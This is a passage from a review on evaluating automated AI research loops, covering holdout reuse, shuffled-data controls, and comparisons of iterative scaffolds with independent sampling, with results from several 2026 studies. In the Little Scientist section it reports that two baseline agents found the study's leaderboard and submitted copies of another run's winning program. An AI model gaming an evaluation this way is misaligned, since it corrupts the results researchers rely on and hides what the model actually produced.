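Arbor uses its test at every merge, so the test also guides the search. The agents don't use the test tasks to design changes, but every new experiment starts from the version that passed this test. If several equally good versions take it, the luckiest is the most likely to pass. Arbor's final score comes from the same test, so it may be partly luck. *Contain, Conform, Compare* found that repeated scores on a benchmark of 58 tasks had a standard deviation of about 1.56 tasks. If Arbor's scores were as noisy, the best of ten equally good versions would score about 2.4 tasks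 above their average by luck, compared with Arbor's total gain of four tasks on the Terminal-Bench test.

On the two model-training problems, the held-out test was a rerun with two new random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in training. This guards against a lucky seed, but a design that works well only on that evaluation text would still pass.

The cleanest solution is a third set of data that nobody uses until the run is over. Jin and colleagues tested the improved BrowseComp agent on two other search benchmarks, which served this purpose. The gains on those benchmarks are better evidence than the score at the gate.

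### Reusing a held-out set

Fresh data are often scarce, so Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a reusable holdout that reveals as little as possible each time an analyst consults it. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares the result on the analyst's own data with the result on the held-out data:

```
if the two results differ by less than a noisy threshold:
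    return the result on the analyst's own data
otherwise:
    return the held-out result plus random noise
    and deduct 1 from the budget
```

If a change scores 75% in development and 74% on the held-out set, an agent using a threshold of about 3 points would usually see 75% again. It learns that the result holds up but doesn't get an exact held-out score to optimize against. If the held-out score is 68%, the agent sees a number near 68% and uses up part of the budget. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops returning scores.

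*The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses this method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set. Small sets also need more noise. On a test of 53 tasks, where each task is worth almost 2 percentage points, the noise could easily hide the small improvements that a loop tends to find late in a run.

### Running the search where there is nothing to find

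Another approach is to measure how often the whole procedure reports a finding when there is no real effect. In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue that the more often a procedure would produce a convincing result without a real effect, the less that result counts as evidence. The control therefore has to include the search and the selection as well as the final test.

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). It analysed each dataset 100 times in its real form and 100 times with every column shuffled, which destroys any relationship between the columns. The researchers also varied details that should not matter, such as the column names or a leading remark in the question.

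The agent sometimes reported a strong relationship even in shuffled data. In some cases it had misunderstood statistical significance, and in others it had run several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. It answered "yes" at least once for each of the 11 real datasets, but only five reliably supported that answer. On a question about school class sizes, the average answer was a weak yes (55.8), but the answers overlapped too much with those for shuffled data to be trustworthy. Asking another agent to judge how stable a conclusion was did not help much, because its estimates were only weakly related to how much the answers varied.

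Nusrat and Nusrat checked Kosmos with a narrower control, a comparison with random genes. It tests one finished hypothesis but not the search that produced it. It also treats genes as interchangeable, although genes in the same pathway tend to vary together, so a random set may be too easy to beat. A full control would run Kosmos on a shuffled dataset for its usual number of cycles and count the discoveries in its reports. None of the Kosmos evaluations described earlier did this.

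## Whether iterating beats making independent attempts

Besides running a search on shuffled data, researchers can check how well an agent would do if it learned nothing between cycles. They give the same model the same number of attempts, with no memory of earlier ones, and keep the best result. If the loop doesn't beat that result, its research state has not improved the outcome.

### The baseline a loop has to beat

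The best score in a loop never falls, because the scaffold keeps the best version so far. A rising curve is therefore weak evidence of learning. One roll of a die averages 3.5 and the best of five rolls averages 5.4, although the later rolls are no better than the first. In general, if a single attempt scores at most x with probability F(x), then:

```
P(best of n independent attempts scores at most x)  =  F(x)^n
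```

A loop of n evaluations should tend to finish above the best of n independent attempts, and the two need equal budgets when compared. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes an answer, then criticises and rewrites it three times. This takes seven calls to the model, so the fair comparison is a majority vote over seven independent answers. In tests on small models, two well-known methods of this kind did worse than repeated sampling using the same number of tokens.

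Whether iterating beats making independent attempts may depend on whether a research agent's budget is measured in evaluations, tokens or money. An agent that rereads a long record in every cycle can use far more tokens per evaluation than one that starts fresh.

In *Φ-Bench* (2026), several models spent 24 iterations improving the training of a language model. Kimi K3's results improved quickly from a weak start, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed flat for long periods. But an unlucky first attempt followed by ordinary ones would also produce a quick improvement, so these results alone can't distinguish learning from luck. Neither can Kosmos's growing number of findings per run.

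### The Little Scientist

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, set out to make an agent follow the scientific method, then tested whether the method helped. The task was DNA motif discovery. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA at certain short patterns, called motifs. An algorithm must work out a protein's motif from stretches of DNA where the protein attaches. Its score is based on the probability that it ranks a real stretch above a decoy.

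The Scientist agent writes the algorithm. In each cycle, it reads its earlier results, states a hypothesis, predicts a range for the score and changes the code. After a quick test on four or five transcription factors, a separate program evaluates the code on 15 and reports where it did badly. The agent must then explain any difference between its prediction and the result before it forms the next hypothesis. When Smith only told agents to follow the scientific method, they tended to skip steps, so the scaffold made them write a file at each stage.

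After several cycles without improvement, a second agent steps in. Smith named it the Kuhn agent after Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher who distinguished normal science from scientific revolutions. It receives the same instructions but not the history of past experiments. Its prompt also contains an assumption to question and an idea from an unrelated field, such as how architects work out which parts of a building carry the load.

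The framework produced an algorithm called DALE. On 132 transcription factors, DALE averaged 0.842, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool, and ran 11 times as fast. Its lead was just as large on the 117 factors not used in the search. So the loop found something useful, but these results don't show which parts of the loop mattered.

### Ten versions of the loop

Smith preregistered an ablation study, writing down the planned comparisons before the first run. The study eventually covered ten versions of the loop, called arms, each with ten runs of 15 evaluated cycles. All runs used the language model GLM-4.7. Some arms lacked one part of the scaffold, such as the predictions, and others lacked all of it. The minimal arm received only the problem, the evaluation interface, a baseline program and its own last attempt.

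For the baseline, Smith collected 114 single attempts using the full scaffold's prompt. Their mean score was 0.7644, with a standard deviation of 0.0736. Repeatedly drawing 15 at random gave an expected best score of 0.8463. A second pool of 88 attempts, using the prompt without the scaffold, had a higher mean (0.7802) but almost the same expected best (0.8455). The last column of the table compares each arm with this second pool.

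| Arm | Average best score after 15 cycles | Compared with the best of 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 0.8896 | Better |
| Scaffold without reconciliation | 0.8544 | Better |
| No scaffold, but with stored records | 0.8497 | Better |
| Scaffold without notes on causes | 0.8488 | No clear difference |
| No scaffold | 0.8460 | No clear difference |
| Scaffold without predictions | 0.8428 | No clear difference |
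| Scaffold, feedback reduced to one score | 0.8318 | Worse |
| No scaffold, feedback reduced to one score | 0.8111 | Worse |
| Scaffold with an enforced worksheet | 0.8066 | Worse |
| Full scaffold | 0.7942 | Worse |

Seven of the ten arms failed to beat independent sampling, and four of those did clearly worse. Only the minimal arm was clearly better than the pool of 114. The full scaffold finished just 0.03 above the average single attempt, although it used about 111 million tokens per run, seven to eight times the roughly 15 million used by fifteen fresh attempts. Most of the scaffold's tokens came from rereading its own context, and only about 4% were new output.

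In the arms where agents predicted scores, the actual score fell within the predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time. The agents were usually too optimistic, and their calibration did not improve during a run. Smith also concludes that the Kuhn agent was unnecessary, but no arm removed only that agent, so the study did not properly test its contribution to the scaffold.

Smith planned the study on the assumption that removing parts of the scaffold could not help, and reported the opposite result as an unplanned finding. The minimal arm was also added to the plan later. With ten runs per arm, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.063 or more between two arms. The minimal arm beat the full scaffold by more than that, but most of the other gaps are too small to show which part of the scaffold did the most harm.

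Two baseline agents that should have been making independent attempts found the study's leaderboard and submitted copies of another run's winning program. Smith deleted all 36 attempts from the affected period.

### A ceiling on single attempts

If the scores of single attempts followed a normal distribution, the best of 15 would on average be 1.74 standard deviations above the mean:

```
normal distribution:   0.7644 + 1.74 × 0.0736  =  0.892
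actual attempts:       0.8463  =  0.7644 + 1.11 × 0.0736
```

The real figure is much lower because the scores bunch near the top and spread out towards the bottom. The best of the 114 attempts scored about 0.869, whereas a normal distribution would put it near 0.95. GLM-4.7 can evidently write a decent algorithm from scratch quite often, but with these prompts it hardly ever writes one that scores above 0.87, so another hundred attempts probably wouldn't raise the best score much.

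The winning arm's average of 0.8896 was higher than the best score among all 202 independent attempts. A normal distribution ignores the ceiling and predicts almost exactly that average for independent attempts, so anyone who estimated the baseline from the mean and standard deviation would wrongly conclude that the loop had added nothing.

### What the minimal arm did with its last attempt

The agent in the minimal arm was still iterating, because it saw its last attempt and could build on it. That arm beat the baseline, so the study is stronger evidence against the scaffold than against iteration.

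The minimal arm's advantage apparently came after ordinary first attempts. It gained 0.1159 over its starting score, which puts the start at about 0.774, between the averages of the two baseline pools. This is some evidence against the objection that the minimal prompt is simply a better prompt, but the study can't rule that out because Smith made no independent attempts with it. The minimal arm used 6.9 million tokens per run, less than half as many as 15 fresh attempts.

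The lead was probably uneven, though. According to Smith, all ten runs finished at or above the baseline of 0.846, yet the 95% confidence interval for their average extends down to that baseline. This can happen if most runs finished barely above it and a few came close to the highest score, 0.999.

Those very high training scores may overstate how good the programs are, and the minimal arm's lead may be partly overfitting. Smith also tested the saved programs on 53 transcription factors with decoys from real human DNA. The best program from the minimal arm scored 0.8740, the best independent attempt 0.8757 and the best program from the full scaffold 0.8774. In one run without the scaffold, the training score eventually passed 1 (apparently possible because it includes a bonus for speed), while the held-out score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699.

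Independent sampling also has this problem. In the pool of 114, the attempt with the best training score did very badly on the held-out test, so choosing from more attempts made the chosen program worse on average. The independent attempt that did best on the held-out test had scored only 0.8023 in training, so a search guided by training scores would have passed over it. The three nearly equal held-out scores show what each method produced at some point, but they are weaker evidence of what it would have submitted.

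Smith concludes that automated research is "sampling, selection, and remixing" and that agents do not reason beyond what they learned in training. The evidence does not support a conclusion this broad. Remixing an earlier program is a form of iteration, and the study has a single author, has not yet been replicated, and covers one problem, one model and 15 cycles per run. Researchers have published on motif discovery for three decades, and DALE combines some standard techniques with newer ones, so a model can make a lot of progress from memory.

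Scoring also required few resources. If each evaluation took a month of laboratory work, even a small improvement in the choice of experiment could justify the scaffold's extra tokens.

### Problems where earlier solutions help

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) gives the clearest evidence that building on earlier results helps. The researchers used a model to search for a faster GPU kernel (a small program for a graphics processor) for an operation used in predicting protein structures. They varied whether the model could start from earlier solutions and whether they kept training it during the search. Every version used GPT-OSS-120B and made 25,600 attempts. The table gives the running time of each version's best kernel in microseconds.

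| | Every attempt starts fresh | Attempts reuse earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Model unchanged | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Model trained during the search | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Reuse alone made the best kernel 2.6 times as fast. Training helped a lot when combined with reuse but made almost no difference without it. The combination beat the best human entry, which took 1,371 microseconds. These figures seem to come from one run each, but gaps this large are unlikely to be luck.

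A fast kernel needs several improvements at once, which may explain why fresh attempts did so badly. Suppose a program needs five independent improvements, and an attempt has a 30% chance of getting any one of them right. A fresh attempt has a 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, chance of getting all five right, so success takes about 410 attempts on average. A loop that works on one improvement at a time and keeps each success needs about 17 attempts. This advantage disappears if the improvements raise the score only in combination, as in the earlier example of learning rate and normalisation.

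The same study found a different pattern in mathematics. On Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, where the aim is to prove the lowest possible upper bound on a constant, 25,600 independent attempts reached 0.380906. OpenEvolve, with the same model and budget, reached only 0.380965. On two other inequalities OpenEvolve did better. (The comparison was somewhat unfair to OpenEvolve, because its long prompts left too little room for many of the answers.)

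A much simpler loop does well on some of these problems. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) used nearly the same rule as *autoresearch*, but tried many edits of the best program in each round. With the same number of model responses, this method beat repeated edits of the original program on circle packing and gave the best single result on the Erdős problem. Adding archives, diversity rules or output from running the code did not help.

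On a third problem, about sums and differences of whole numbers, the loop had no advantage. Both methods started from a program that looked only at numbers below 250, whereas the best known solutions use far larger ones, possibly in the millions. When the researchers changed the model, removed the starting program and described what good solutions look like, the result rose from about 95% to 99% of AlphaEvolve's score.

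Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, asked GPT-5 for ways to train a small language model faster, with 80 ideas in each round. From the second round on, the best idea from a search that used earlier results beat the best of the same number of independent ideas. This comparison covered only three rounds, or 240 ideas for each approach. In longer searches, Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early.

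Simple reuse also did fairly well in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026). The paper compared independent attempts with a sequential method that shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors. On nine mathematical problems, with $20 for each method, the sequential method was ahead on four, behind on two and level on three. In ten machine-learning competitions, it was ahead in seven and behind in three. The sequential method ignores scores when it chooses which programs to show, so reusing earlier programs may help even without favoring those that scored best.

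Both methods were competitive with ShinkaEvolve, which has many more parts. Independent attempts equalled or beat it on four of the nine mathematical problems, and the sequential method did so on six. On one problem, every method reached a bound of 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem, every method reached 0.3482, a larger improvement than any of them had found by searching.

### Choosing the best attempt

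Independent sampling works only if something can recognise the best attempt. In *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026), for example, GPT-4o mini had to turn questions into database queries. It scored 0.418 with a single attempt, but 0.373 when it made three attempts and kept the first that returned any result. An agent that corrected its query using the database scored 0.438 on the same budget. The sampling method's poor score may be partly due to its higher temperature, which makes the model's output more random.

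Iterating can lose its advantage when independent attempts get the same checks. *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite descriptions of problems so that a solver could handle them better. A single attempt improved 64 of 150 test cases, and the best of five independent attempts improved 101. An agent that diagnosed and repaired its own work, and also produced five valid candidates, had no clear advantage over the best of five.

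*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) falls between these extremes. In it, a model writes the reward that trains a simulated agent to open doors and fetch objects. With equal training budgets, agents trained on a reward revised after each result succeeded 86.7% of the time on one task, compared with 60.1% for the best of three independent rewards. On another task the figures were 97.6% and 92.3%, and on a third both methods scored 24.3%.

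### What the agent reads and which model reads it

How much history a model uses may matter as much as whether it uses any. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025), a model designed programs to answer exam questions, drawing on all the earlier designs, the seven best so far, or only the initial examples. Using all the earlier designs worked worse than ignoring them, and using only the seven best worked about as well as ignoring them. The best designs from the three conditions averaged 55.0%, 60.3% and 60.0% respectively on the training questions, and 52.2%, 55.2% and 55.9% on new questions.

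This fits Smith's results, where the arm that reread the most did worst and the arm that saw only its last attempt did best. It also fits the improvement Cai and colleagues saw after clearing an agent's conversation. A loop may therefore lose to independent sampling because the agent reads too much of its own history, even when the earlier work contains something worth keeping. Arbor's ablations suggest that well-organised lessons can help, but they only compare loops with each other, not with independent attempts.

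The model matters too, as it did in Corral. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) let five agents carry their experience from one task to related ones. On average, this helped them find better solutions sooner within a fixed budget. But when the comparison used equal numbers of candidate solutions, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept a substantial advantage. Smith tested only one model, so it's unclear how a stronger one would have done with the full scaffold.

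### Dividing a budget between the two

In practice, the question is how much to spend on each approach. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, give a rule for problems that an attempt either solves or does not. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and costs c dollars, the best method for a large budget is the one with the highest value of:

```
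−ln(1 − p) / c

single call:   p = 10%, c = $0.05    value  =  2.1
agent run:     p = 60%, c = $1.00    value  =  0.9
```

In this invented example, an attempt by the agent is six times as likely to succeed as a single call. But a dollar buys 20 single calls, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 88%.

Dong and Shigida found that independent calls solved more of 216 competitive programming problems than one long agent run or three shorter ones, with up to $2 spent per problem. Independent calls also did better when the number of calls was equal. However, the competition's judge checked every independent attempt, so it could pick out one correct program among dozens of wrong ones, and few research questions have such a judge.

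A search can also combine the two approaches, as Sakarvadia and colleagues did successfully when they refined the best of many independent attempts. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, compared 30 search methods on 12 combinations of model and problem. They did not test iteration against independent attempts, since even their simplest method was a greedy loop. No method was reliably best, but early progress predicted the final score. Starting several searches, dropping the weak ones and giving their budget to the rest worked better than committing to one randomly chosen method.

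Dong and Shigida's rule assumes that every attempt has the same nonzero chance of success. None of Smith's 202 independent attempts had a training score above 0.87. For anyone who needed a higher score, the chance of success would be close to zero, and the money would be better spent on improving an existing program.
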